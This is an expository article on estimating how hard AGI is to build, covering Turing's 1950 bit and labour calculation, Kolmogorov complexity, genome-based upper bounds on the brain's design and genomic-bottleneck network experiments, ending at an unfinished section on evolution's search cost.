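# Estimating the difficulty of AGI before it is built: information bounds, roadmaps and their track record

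## What it means to estimate the difficulty of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the broad range of intellectual tasks. Researchers have tried to estimate how hard it would be to build one since the early days of electronic computers. Some estimate how much information the system must contain, while others divide it into capabilities and judge how far off each one is. The human brain is their only working example of general intelligence, and they do not always mean the same thing by "hard".

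### Turing's calculation

Alan Turing made an early estimate of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play this imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. No such machine existed by 2000, but his reasoning about what the machine would need does not depend on the date.

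Turing measured storage in binary digits, or bits. One bit settles a choice between two alternatives, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, and a device with N distinct states has a capacity of log₂ N bits. A wheel with three positions stores about 1.6 bits, and the computer then at work in Manchester stored about 165,000. Estimates for the human brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing inclined to the lower values, supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10⁹ bits. He saw programming, rather than hardware, as the remaining problem, because a store of 10⁷ bits was already practicable and the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about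 a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate 10⁹ digits take one person a million days, or roughly 2,700 years. Sixty people who work every day of the year for fifty years produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1,095,000,000 digits,

which is the amount he wanted. The sum is a loose one. With 250 working days a year the total drops to 750 million, and if his digits were decimal, each carries about 3.3 bits and the same labour yields some 3.6 × 10⁹ bits. Corrections of this size hardly matter. The condition that Turing attached could change the answer by any amount: the workers might finish in time "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Sixty programmers would have to write a billion digits correctly at the first attempt, in imitation of a mind whose workings nobody understood.

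Turing concluded that a faster method was desirable, and proposed writing a much smaller program, the mind of a child, and then teaching it. He attributed an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and many blank sheets. If so, programmers need to write only the mechanism, and education supplies the rest. He assumed that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. He did not estimate the size of this "child machine", and he left open whether it should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference.

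Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then alter the design and teach the next machine. He compared this procedure with evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, the alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose the next alteration instead of waiting for chance to produce an improvement.

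### Five meanings of difficulty

The argument of 1950 involves at least five quantities, and the word "difficulty" can refer to any of them.

1. Description length of the design: the number of bits it takes to write the system down completely, in a stated language, before it has learned anything. In Turing's scheme this is the size of the child program.
2. Information learned from data: the bits that education adds. If the notebook picture is right, these make up most of his 10⁹.
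3. Computation: the number of elementary operations it takes to run the finished system, or to train it. Turing considered mainly the running, and thought the machines of his day fast enough.
4. Search cost: the trials, computation or research it takes to find a design, as distinct from the length of the design once someone has it. The wastepaper basket stands for this cost, and the sum of sixty workers over fifty years sets it to zero.
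5. Human research effort: the working time that people spend, here 60 × 50 = 3,000 person-years. Part of it pays for search and part for the plain labour of writing down what the search has found. Evolution paid a search cost with no research effort at all.

Reducing one of these usually increases another. The child machine has a shorter design than the adult one, but a teacher must supply the missing information. Turing noted that if the teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one signal a second, day and night, 10⁹ bits would take about 32 years. Turing therefore also wanted other channels, especially a language in which the teacher could give orders.

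A short program can be extremely hard to find, so a program's description length can greatly understate the effort needed to find it. The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is an example small enough to count. Players write rule tables for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time as it moves along an endless tape. With five internal states and two symbols, the table has ten entries, and each entry has 21 possible fillings: two symbols to write, times two directions to move, times five states to enter next, plus the instruction to halt. That makes 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201 machines. Any one of them can be identified with 44 bits, less than six typed letters occupy on an ordinary computer. In the version of the game that counts steps, the winner is the machine that runs longest from a blank tape before halting.

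*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) recounts how long it took to identify those 44 bits. A two-day contest at the University of Dortmund in 1983 produced a machine that ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether a better one existed. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state game, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the record. An online collaboration of hundreds of people, most without academic posts, proved it in 2024 after two years' work. Even after redundant machines were excluded, 181,385,789 remained to be decided, and thirteen of these needed individual proofs because no general technique worked on them.

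A computer that judged a million machines a second would get through all 16.7 trillion in about 193 days. But the machines were hard to judge, because one that is still running may halt later or never, and no general procedure decides which. The work a search takes depends on both the number of candidates and how much work it takes to judge each one, and the length of the design limits only the number. Turing's experimenter faces a milder form of this problem, because he cannot judge a child machine until he has taught it.

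The game is harder than the search for AGI in one respect. Only the single best machine wins the game, whereas many different programs might count as generally intelligent, and a search with many acceptable answers ends sooner. Turing thought that a learner looking for behaviour that satisfies its teacher probably has very many solutions to choose from. The 44 bits therefore don't indicate the size of the search for AGI, though they do show that a short design doesn't imply an easy search.

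### Shortest programs and bounds

The length of a description depends on the language in which someone writes it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that removes most of this dependence by taking the shortest program of all. In the notation of Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*,

C_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

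Here x is a string of bits, U is a universal computer (one that can imitate any other), p is a program and |p| is its length. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has very low complexity because the program only needs to contain the pattern and the count. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million bits.

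The complexity of x still depends somewhat on the reference machine U. A Python programmer can use a short Lisp program for x by putting a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of it, and a Lisp programmer can do the reverse. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most a constant, the length of the longer interpreter, which is the same for every x. This result is called the invariance theorem. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* almost without ambiguity. But the theorem sets no upper limit on the constant, which can be arbitrarily large in practice, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns.

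The choice of machine matters more when the object being described is small. An interpreter of 10⁵ bits makes little difference to a system of 10⁹ bits, but for a learning program of a few thousand bits, the choice of machine can affect the total length more than the program does. In the extreme case, someone could devise a language in which a single keyword stands for a complete AGI. The description in that language would be a few bits long, and all the difficulty would have moved into the interpreter. A figure in bits therefore means little unless we know which interpreter it assumes and how much that interpreter already contains.

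No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Bédard proves this by assuming that such a program exists and using it inside a second program, which goes through all strings in order until it finds one with a complexity above some number B, then prints that string. Apart from B, the second program has a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and B takes up only about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits. If B is 1,100, the whole program is about 1,021 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print, so the assumed program cannot exist.

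One can still bracket the true amount between an upper bound, which it cannot exceed, and a lower bound, which it cannot fall below. Upper bounds are easy to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. The crudest such program is a print command followed by x in full. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a way to improve on this bound by running all possible programs in parallel and keeping the shortest that has produced x so far. The bound falls as the search finds shorter programs, but in general there is no way to know when it has reached the true amount.

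Proving a lower bound is much harder than proving an upper bound, because it requires ruling out every shorter program, including those nobody has thought of. A counting argument proves that most strings can't be compressed by much, but it doesn't identify any of those strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻² programs shorter than n − 2 bits, so more than three quarters of the strings have no program that saves more than two bits.

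AGI is a class of programs rather than a particular string, so its description length is the length of the shortest program that satisfies the definition. Any single working design gives an upper bound, which is why the human genome, about three billion letters long, attracts so much attention. A lower bound would require showing that no program shorter than the bound satisfies the definition. Turing thought 10⁹ bits would be enough, and perhaps more than enough, which amounts to an upper bound without a proof.

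### Which AGI, and by which route

Changing the definition of AGI changes the estimate, because the length of the shortest program depends on the test it has to pass. The definition at the head of this section is close to the one in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which refers to human-comparable cognitive performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests it with the batteries that psychologists use on people. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at new tasks. An adult standard requires the system to contain what a person learns through education, whereas Chollet's comes closer to testing the child machine alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones,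 2026) concludes that such definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against defining AGI by performance, because no system with finite resources could perform well at everything. It prefers to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The objection is strongest against definitions that require more than human breadth, since people also have finite resources. But the two kinds of definition do differ in the number of bits they require, because a store of separate skills grows with each skill, while a learner's program can stay the same length.

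Whether anything remains to estimate also depends on how AGI is defined. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a deliberately narrow definition, a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

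Even if AGI is almost built, a bit count doesn't show what is missing. A program with nine tenths of its bits in place may do nothing at all. A roadmap lists what is missing as an ordered set of capabilities or milestones between present systems and AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well and how broadly they perform, and rated the language models of its time "Emerging", which is below "Competent". *A Definition of AGI* scores each ability separately against its adult standard, so it can show that a model is strong in general knowledge but very weak in long-term memory.

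Armstrong and colleagues classify a prediction of a milestone's date as a timeline, and a prediction that whoever carries out certain steps will succeed as a plan. A roadmap resembles a plan, often with a timeline attached, and anyone who proposes one must defend the choice of steps. A valid bound in bits holds whatever route the builders take, so it cannot show them which route to choose.

Turing raised this choice in his last paragraphs, where he asked in which intellectual field machines should first compete with people. Many favoured something abstract, such as chess. Another option was to buy a machine the best sense organs available and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing things out and naming them, as one does for a child. His estimates of 10⁹ bits and 3,000 person-years gave no reason to prefer either approach. He wrote that he did not know which was right and that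 people should try both.

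## The genome as an upper limit on the information in a brain's design

Turing did not say how large his child machine would be, but biology offers a way to set an upper limit. Every human brain grows from a fertilised egg, whose inherited instructions are mostly in its DNA. If those instructions fix the brain's design before it has learned anything, the description length of that design cannot exceed the information in the genome. This argument is known as the genome bound.

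### Counting the letters

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs. Each one is a choice among four letters, A, C, G and T, and a choice among four takes two bits, so the total is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or 750 million bytes. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but the second copy adds little because the two are nearly identical. A blog post, *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, puts the difference between one person's genome and a reference genome at about 4 megabytes.

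This total covers the whole body, not just the brain, and includes many DNA letters that seem to do nothing. Warren Smith's *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006) lists the genome sizes of some thirty organisms and replicating molecules. A lily has about 37 times as much DNA as a person, and a zebrafish has more than four times as much as a pufferfish. Smith concludes that about 98 per cent of human DNA is junk, which leaves roughly 10⁸ bits. The blog post gives a more cautious estimate, counting 10 to 15 per cent of the genome as functional, or 75 to 115 megabytes. Less than 2 per cent codes for proteins, but another 3 to 13 per cent has changed more slowly than the rest over evolutionary time, which suggests that mutations there did harm. Selection can protect only a limited amount of information against mutation, which is another reason to expect the functional part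 to be small.

The upper bound still holds if junk DNA is left out, provided that it really is junk, because any filler could replace it. The further reductions that various authors make are less safe.

### Four ways to a smaller number

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the information in the brain's design at 25 million bytes. He held that the genome is so repetitive that lossless compression, which discards nothing, would shrink it to about 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. The genome does contain a lot of repetition. One sequence of about 300 letters, called Alu, occurs more than a million times and makes up about 11 per cent of human DNA, according to Smith. A million copies written out in full take 600 million bits. A compressor could store the sequence once and add a list of 32-bit addresses, which would take 32 million bits. But the copies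 have picked up different mutations, and a lossless file must record every one. Fifty million bytes for 3 billion letters is only 0.13 bits per letter, and random mutations don't compress. The 50-million-byte figure is therefore hard to believe for a lossless record of the whole genome, though it is believable as an estimate for only the letters that matter.

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen estimates that human and chimpanzee DNA differ by 250 million bits. He counts two bits for each of the roughly 125 million base pairs that differ, about 4 per cent of the genome. Nobody knows how much of this difference concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument, which leaves 125 million bits, as much information as about 25 million words of English.

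Two bits per letter are enough to specify the letters but not their positions, which anyone editing a chimpanzee genome into a human one would also need. The chimpanzee genome project, which Smith quotes, counted 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions or deletions. Marking 40 million places in a sequence of 3 billion letters takes about 7.7 bits per place, or some 300 million bits, which is more than Nielsen allows for the letters. On the other hand, he counts differences in junk DNA at the full two bits per letter. He calls all his numbers very rough, and the halving for the brain is a guess that isn't based on a measurement.

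Eric Baum, in *What Is Thought?* (2004), counted proteins. Smith recounts the argument with corrected numbers. The genome has about 23,000 genes, and each codes for a protein, a chain of perhaps 300 amino acids of 20 kinds. Spelling out one chain takes log₂ 20³⁰⁰, or about 1,297 bits, so all of them together take 30 million. Baum doubled this to allow for regulation, the instructions on when and where to make each protein. But a body doesn't need those exact chains, only chains that do the same jobs. An experiment had found that about one random chain in 10¹¹ binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Suppose that every job is about as easy to fill. Then in a fixed list of random chains, the first one that works will stand somewhere around position 10¹¹, and it takes only 37 bits to write that position down. With the doubling for regulation, the whole human being comes to

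2 × 23,341 × log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 1.7 million bits.

Smith admits that this extrapolates dramatically from a single measured job. But the total depends on the logarithm of how rare working chains are, so it would only double if they were as rare as one in 10²². Baum's own result was more than four times as large, which Smith attributes to an arithmetic error.

Smith's own count leaves out the make-up of the proteins altogether. He treats a cell as a set of chemicals whose concentrations rise and fall according to equations. Someone who knew the equations and the starting concentrations could in principle compute the growth of the entire body, brain included, so he asks how many bits it takes to write these down. He assumes 23,000 proteins and 10,000 other important chemicals, D = 33,000 in all, and supposes that two others typically affect each chemical directly. The description then has three parts:

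- the network of influences: D log₂(D(D − 1)/2) bits
- eight coefficients of six bits for each chemical: 48D bits
- a starting concentration of five bits for each chemical: 5D bits

Smith's total is 2.4 million bits. Cells also cut and splice the RNA copies of their genes, and biologists disagreed about whether the pieces regulate anything. In a second model he counts the pieces too, which raises D to 414,800 and the total to 32.4 million bits. (His formula calls for logarithms to base 2, but his results match natural logarithms. With base 2 the totals are 2.7 and 37 million, well within the factor of three that he allows for error.)

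His last and most drastic step is to assign only 2 per cent of each total to human intelligence, because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98 per cent alike. This gives a "blueprint" of 6 or 81 kilobytes, and he lets each figure vary by a factor of four in either direction.

| Estimate | What it describes | Assumption that drives it | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | The whole body | Every letter counts | 6 billion | 750 million |
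| *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* | The whole body | 10–15% of the letters matter | 600–920 million | 75–115 million |
| Kurzweil | The brain | Compression to about a fifteenth, then half for the brain | 200 million | 25 million |
| Nielsen | What a human brain adds to a chimpanzee's | Half of the differing letters concern the brain | 125 million | 16 million |
| Baum, as corrected by Smith | The whole body | Every protein's job is as easy to fill as binding ATP | 1.7 million | 210,000 |
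| Smith, before the 2% step | The whole body | Two influences on each chemical; spliced pieces left out or counted | 2.4 or 32 million | 0.3 or 4 million |
| Smith, after the 2% step | What human intelligence adds to an animal's | 2% of the total | 48,000 or 650,000 | 6,000 or 81,000 |

### The price of an ape

Smith takes his 2 per cent from a letter-by-letter comparison of DNA but applies it to a network of interacting chemicals, and the comparison does not determine how much of that network is new. According to the press release he cites for the similarity, only 29 per cent of genes code for identical proteins in the two species. If every protein that differs at all counted as new, the share would be 71 per cent, and his blueprint would grow to about 0.2 or 2.9 megabytes. That is surely too much, because the typical human protein has changed in only one place since the common ancestor,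 and many of the changes have nothing to do with the mind.

Smith cross-checks his estimate by taking the 40 million differences between the two genomes, keeping the 2 per cent that fall outside junk DNA, and allowing ten bits for each, which gives 8 million bits. He halves this because about half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, and halves it again if only changes in protein-coding stretches matter. This leaves 2 to 4 million bits, or 250 to 500 kilobytes, which is several times his larger figure and at least forty times his smaller one. He closes the gap by scaling the result down in proportion to his protein-level count, but the size of that count is part of what he set out to check.

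A more basic problem affects Nielsen's figure as well as Smith's. Both measure a difference. Write C(human | ape) for the length of the shortest program that turns the design of an ape's brain into the design of a human one. Apart from a small overhead,

C(human) ≤ C(ape) + C(human | ape).

Smith and Nielsen estimate the last term and take the ape's design as given. But nobody has built an artificial ape, and a software update of a few kilobytes is useless without the program it updates. Apes can see, move around, remember places and learn from reward, and anyone building an AGI has to supply whichever of these abilities the definition of AGI requires.

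Smith and Nielsen both acknowledge that their estimates depend on which animal they start from. Smith says that readers who draw the line at another animal should rescale his numbers, and he reckons that starting from the mouse would allow 5 to 15 times as much information. Baum held that intelligence varies smoothly from bacteria through honeybees and dogs to people, which leaves no obvious place to draw the line. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what people share with chimpanzees, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the 125 million bits they don't share.

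Only the figures without the discount can bound the whole design. Baum's and Smith's totals of a few million bits omit the discount, but they depend on simplified models of the cell that nobody has tested by growing anything. The functional part of the genome is still small, at around 100 megabytes, and is a much safer limit.

### Kilobytes of program

Smith found his result surprisingly small. He and many other programmers had written longer programs without producing anything like a mind. For comparison, he listed the sizes of about two dozen programs. The Debian version of the Linux operating system had about 60 million lines, the text editor Emacs had 630,000, and ALICE, a chatbot that won prizes in an annual Turing-test contest, took up 1.8 megabytes compressed.

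Smith singled out two entries that fall between 6 and 81 kilobytes. One was Hayek (75 kilobytes), a program with which Baum and Igor Durdanovic tried to produce intelligence by running an artificial economy. The other was the file of universal linguistic principles (22 kilobytes) from a parser built on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Smith suggested that the ideas about intelligence behind both were perhaps close to correct. But his list also contains a 16-kilobyte routine for dividing polygons into triangles, and its size is not a sign of insight into the mind. Hayek, with another 14 kilobytes of code, failed to learn to solve Rubik's Cube, which a contest entry on the same list solved in 528 characters.

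The list is better evidence that the length of existing software is a poor guide to the length a task requires. One widely used component library shrank from 125,000 lines to 15,000 when its makers moved it to another programming language, even though they added functions. Most programmers never try to be brief, so the size of Emacs is a very loose upper bound on the description length of a text editor.

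### DNA without a cell

In 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Kurzweil's use of the genome, arguing on his blog that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He said it holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional rules for their use, and the brain emerges as cells interact during development. In his view, getting from the sequence to a brain would require understanding how all the proteins fold and what they do to each other. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain that way. He said he had used the size of the genome only to set an upper limit on the amount of information in the brain before it interacts with its environment, and that a complicated route from genome to brain does not increase that amount.

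A counting argument supports Kurzweil. If development is a fixed process in which each genome leads to one result, genomes of n bits can produce at most 2ⁿ different results, however complicated the process is. Suppose that only one outcome in 2ᵏ would meet the requirements of a working brain by chance. If the process has no built-in bias towards brains, the chance that any of those genomes produces a working brain is at most about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. When the requirements exceed the genome by 30 bits, that is one chance in a billion. Development can produce something that looks far more complicated than the genome, as a computer game can generate a whole landscape from a short seed number. But a player who wants a particular castle on a particular hill must search through an enormous number of seeds. Similarly, random DNA yields random proteins, which fold into intricate but mostly useless shapes. Chance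 events in the womb also add detail, but detail that could have come out differently without harm is not part of the design.

The weak point in this reply is its assumption that the process has no bias. A cell contains machinery adapted to reading DNA and acting on it, but genes encode most of that machinery, so the count already includes it. The count leaves out the egg's initial state, which a mother passes on partly outside her DNA. Smith allows five bits for each starting concentration, for a total of 0.16 million or 2.1 million bits. The total is higher if the arrangement of the egg's contents matters as well as their amounts, but it would have to be enormous to change a limit of 100 megabytes.

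Myers's objection is stronger when the bound is applied to computers. By the invariance theorem, a bound stated in one language holds in another once the length of an interpreter is added. To state the genome bound in Python, one must add the length of a program that simulates enough chemistry to grow a brain from DNA. Nobody has written such a program, so its length is unknown. The basic laws of physics can be stated briefly, which suggests that the program need not be long. But simulating nine months of growth atom by atom would take far too much computation, and every shortcut that made it feasible would lengthen the program. The bound therefore holds only with an unknown addition, and it doesn't ensure that a design of that length would run at a useful speed. The addition matters most for the smallest figures. Comparing 81 kilobytes of cell chemistry with 75 kilobytes of C++ leaves out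 the length of the interpreter needed to translate between them.

### What upbringing supplies

A newborn child cannot pass Turing's test or any other test of adult intelligence. The information the child lacks has to come from outside. Posfai, in *An Exploration of Feasibility of Computing the Connectome*, estimates that more data flows into the brain in four minutes than the chromosomes contain, and concludes that the main sources of the brain's complexity are external.

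However, people retain very little of this flow. Smith uses 3 million bits per second for the input from the eyes, but only about 5 bits per second for what people retain from reading or listening. Even at the lower rate, under six days of continuous listening would supply 2.4 million bits, and about 75 days would supply 32 million. Smith therefore agrees with Baum that culture contributes more to human intelligence than genes do. He explains that his blueprint covers only what enables people, unlike other animals, to build and maintain a culture.

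*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* tries to count the information from both the genome and learning. It allows 150 megabytes, at the high end, for the language a child overhears before age ten, and 5.5 megabytes for the textbooks of a college degree. Together with the functional genome, an adult's intelligence would fit into less than 300 megabytes. This estimate depends on speech containing most of what children learn by looking at things and handling them. In support, the post points out that intelligence can develop without eyesight. But blind children still touch, lift and drop things, and adults seldom describe what happens when a full cup tips.

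The usual reply to this objection is that the genome bound applies only to the child machine, before any education. This reply is fair if intelligence is defined as skill at learning, as Chollet defines it. If the definition is based on a well-educated adult, the genome alone doesn't set an upper limit on the information required, and the learned bits must be added. Those bits need not be hard to get, since much of the material exists as text and recordings.

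Some of the brain's design can also come from the environment, and this is harder to set aside. Every child meets light, gravity, faces and speech, so a short genetic rule that directs attention to voices can produce elaborate circuits for language. Nielsen attaches a similar condition to his estimate, that the genes are enough only for a child who grows up in a reasonable environment. A machine trained on different data may lack something that the genome never had to encode, and its designers would then have to supply it through more design information or better data.

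### The genomic bottleneck

The figures so far limit how long the inherited design can be, and they also imply that it can't be a wiring diagram. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the roundworm *C. elegans* with humans. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries, which fits easily in its genome of 200 million bits. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and even a list of only the connections that exist would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the human genome can hold. Because of this gap, called the genomic bottleneck, the genome must contain rules that produce the wiring.

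Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, but a grid alone doesn't explain abilities like web-spinning, which spiders have soon after birth. Anthony Zador, who co-wrote the paper, had discussed such abilities in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019). Khan and Venkatesan's *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* summarises his argument as the view that brains rely on innate structure encoded in the genome rather than on learning from data alone. If he is right, the short rules have to produce circuits that already work. The 2024 experiments tested whether artificial networks could meet both requirements, short rules and working circuits.

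The method uses two networks. The larger one, the p-network (p for phenotype), performs the task. The smaller one, the g-network (g for genome), generates the larger one's connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a label in binary digits. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so that running it over all pairs fills in the entire p-network. The aim is to minimise

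J = E₀(G) + λH(G),

where G is the artificial genome, E₀(G) is the error of the p-network before it has had any training of its own, H(G) is the information in the genome, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. In practice the researchers used the number of parameters in the g-network as a stand-in for H, fixed it in advance, and minimised the error.

In each round, the researchers trained a p-network briefly on the task, then trained the g-network to approximate the improved connection strengths. The g-network's output became the next p-network's starting point. After 500 rounds on images of handwritten digits, a g-network with 1,973 parameters could generate a p-network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. That p-network recognised 94 per cent of new digits without any training, against about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79 per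 cent. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, so the g-network had encoded which connections should be strong as well as the overall distribution of strengths.

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that the bottleneck would also extract features useful for other tasks, but in a first test, a p-network generated for digits learned to recognise pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random connections. They suspected that digits were too simple to require general knowledge about images, and moved on to harder tasks.

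The researchers used a nine-layer network to classify colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. With 92-fold compression, it began at 76 per cent correct, compared with 89 per cent after full training. From there it improved no faster than an ordinary network does from the same level. This time the knowledge did transfer to another dataset, photographs of house numbers. The compressed starting point worked as well there as a direct copy of all the trained connections, with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring the last two layers alone slowed learning.

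In two video games, BeamRider and Space Invaders, networks with roughly 3 million parameters that had been compressed about 500-fold or more played almost as well at the start of training as trained networks did. In BeamRider this held up to about 3,500-fold. A simulated running animal, the HalfCheetah, allowed much less compression. Its network had only 6,092 parameters, and the main result came at 4.9-fold. Uncompressed networks often learned to make the animal tumble along or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running, but the compressed ones made it run in the ordinary way. When gravity was raised by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner.

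### What the compression ratios are worth

The compression ratios, which range from 4.9 to 3,500, reflect the networks as much as the tasks. A network with far more parameters than it needs will compress well, and the paper notes that simple pruning can remove 90 per cent of the parameters from many networks with little loss. The brain's ratio is 10⁵ or more, well above any in these experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could reach such ratios, because the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A label that singles out one neuron among 10¹⁰ needs just 34 binary digits. But this determines only the size of the g-network's input, not how many further parameters the rules for a cortex would take.

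The training loop also had an advantage that evolution lacks, as the paper acknowledges. Each new genome took over what the previous p-network had learned, whereas animals do not encode what they learn in their genes. The experiments therefore show that short rules for competent networks exist, at least for these tasks, but not how hard those rules are to find by trial and error.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applied the idea to networks made of repeated modules. The networks read a string of bits one at a time. One task was to report whether the number of ones among the last n bits was odd or even, for every n up to a limit N. The other was to report whether the latest bit matched the bit n steps earlier. Each increase in N added a copy of the same module, so only the connections between modules, and the outputs, still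 needed training. With 80 neurons in a module, each addition brings 6,400 new connections if the network learns them directly. A small g-network instead generated each connection from the two neurons it joins and the module's number, and its parameter count hardly grew as N rose.

Networks of both kinds solved the tasks up to N = 40. Those with generated connections (g-networks) withstood random disturbance better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. But they trained less reliably, since some made no progress for a while, depending on their random starting values.

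The generated connections were similar from one module to the next, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, while directly learned connections were barely correlated (0.05 to 0.14). This similarity explains how so few parameters could suffice, but it depends on the task being repetitive. The odd-or-even task repeats one operation at every step, so the same wiring pattern can be used throughout. A g-network would have much less to reuse in a task made of many unrelated parts. Whether general intelligence is more like a repetitive task or a varied one is an old dispute.

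### One principle or many

An experiment on ferrets suggests that the brain reuses a common method. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. That cortex then developed a map of small areas that each respond to a particular orientation, a structure typical of the visual cortex. Nielsen, who describes the work, notes that the map was more disorderly than the usual one. The ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions, so they could see at least crudely with this part of the brain. Nielsen considers this limited support for common principles, because the tests covered only very rough aspects of vision.

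Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the opposite view. In his "Society of Mind" theory, intelligence arises from many simple processes that differ greatly from one another. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, and that many of them are involved in demonstrably different activities. Nielsen also notes that people in all cultures share very specific behaviours, from music and dance to verbs and swear words, which suggests that much specialised behaviour is built in. He remains unconvinced by Minsky's view because different regions could still arise from common principles, much as gravity explains the different motions of comets and planets.

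The genome bound is consistent with a brain that uses many separate mechanisms and with one that relies on a single learning rule. If Nielsen's 125 million bits were divided equally among 500 regions, each would get 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, which is enough for a substantial program. The same 125 million bits could also consist of one short learning rule and many minor adjustments. The difference matters greatly for research, because one rule would be much easier to look for than 500 unrelated mechanisms.

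Nielsen doubts that anyone will find an intelligent program of a thousand lines or less, but he recommends working as though one existed, because the search may turn up the ideas that a longer program needs. He ends with a story from the 1980s in which the mathematician Jack Schwartz, asked for his opinion during a debate on AI, said that some of these developments might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

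## What evolution shows about the cost of finding the design

The genome bound limits how long the brain's design can be, but even a short design may take a very long search to find. Suppose that evolution had worked by pure guessing, with every creature trying out one random design. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Since 10⁴⁰ is about 2¹³³, that many guesses could settle only about 133 bits. Smith's smallest figure for what human intelligence adds to an animal's is 48,000 bits, far more than guessing could settle. Evolution must therefore have built up its designs gradually by keeping partial successes. The amount of search it needed depends on how much information natural selection can accumulate, and on whether a path of partial successes leads to intelligence.

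### Breeding flies to send a message

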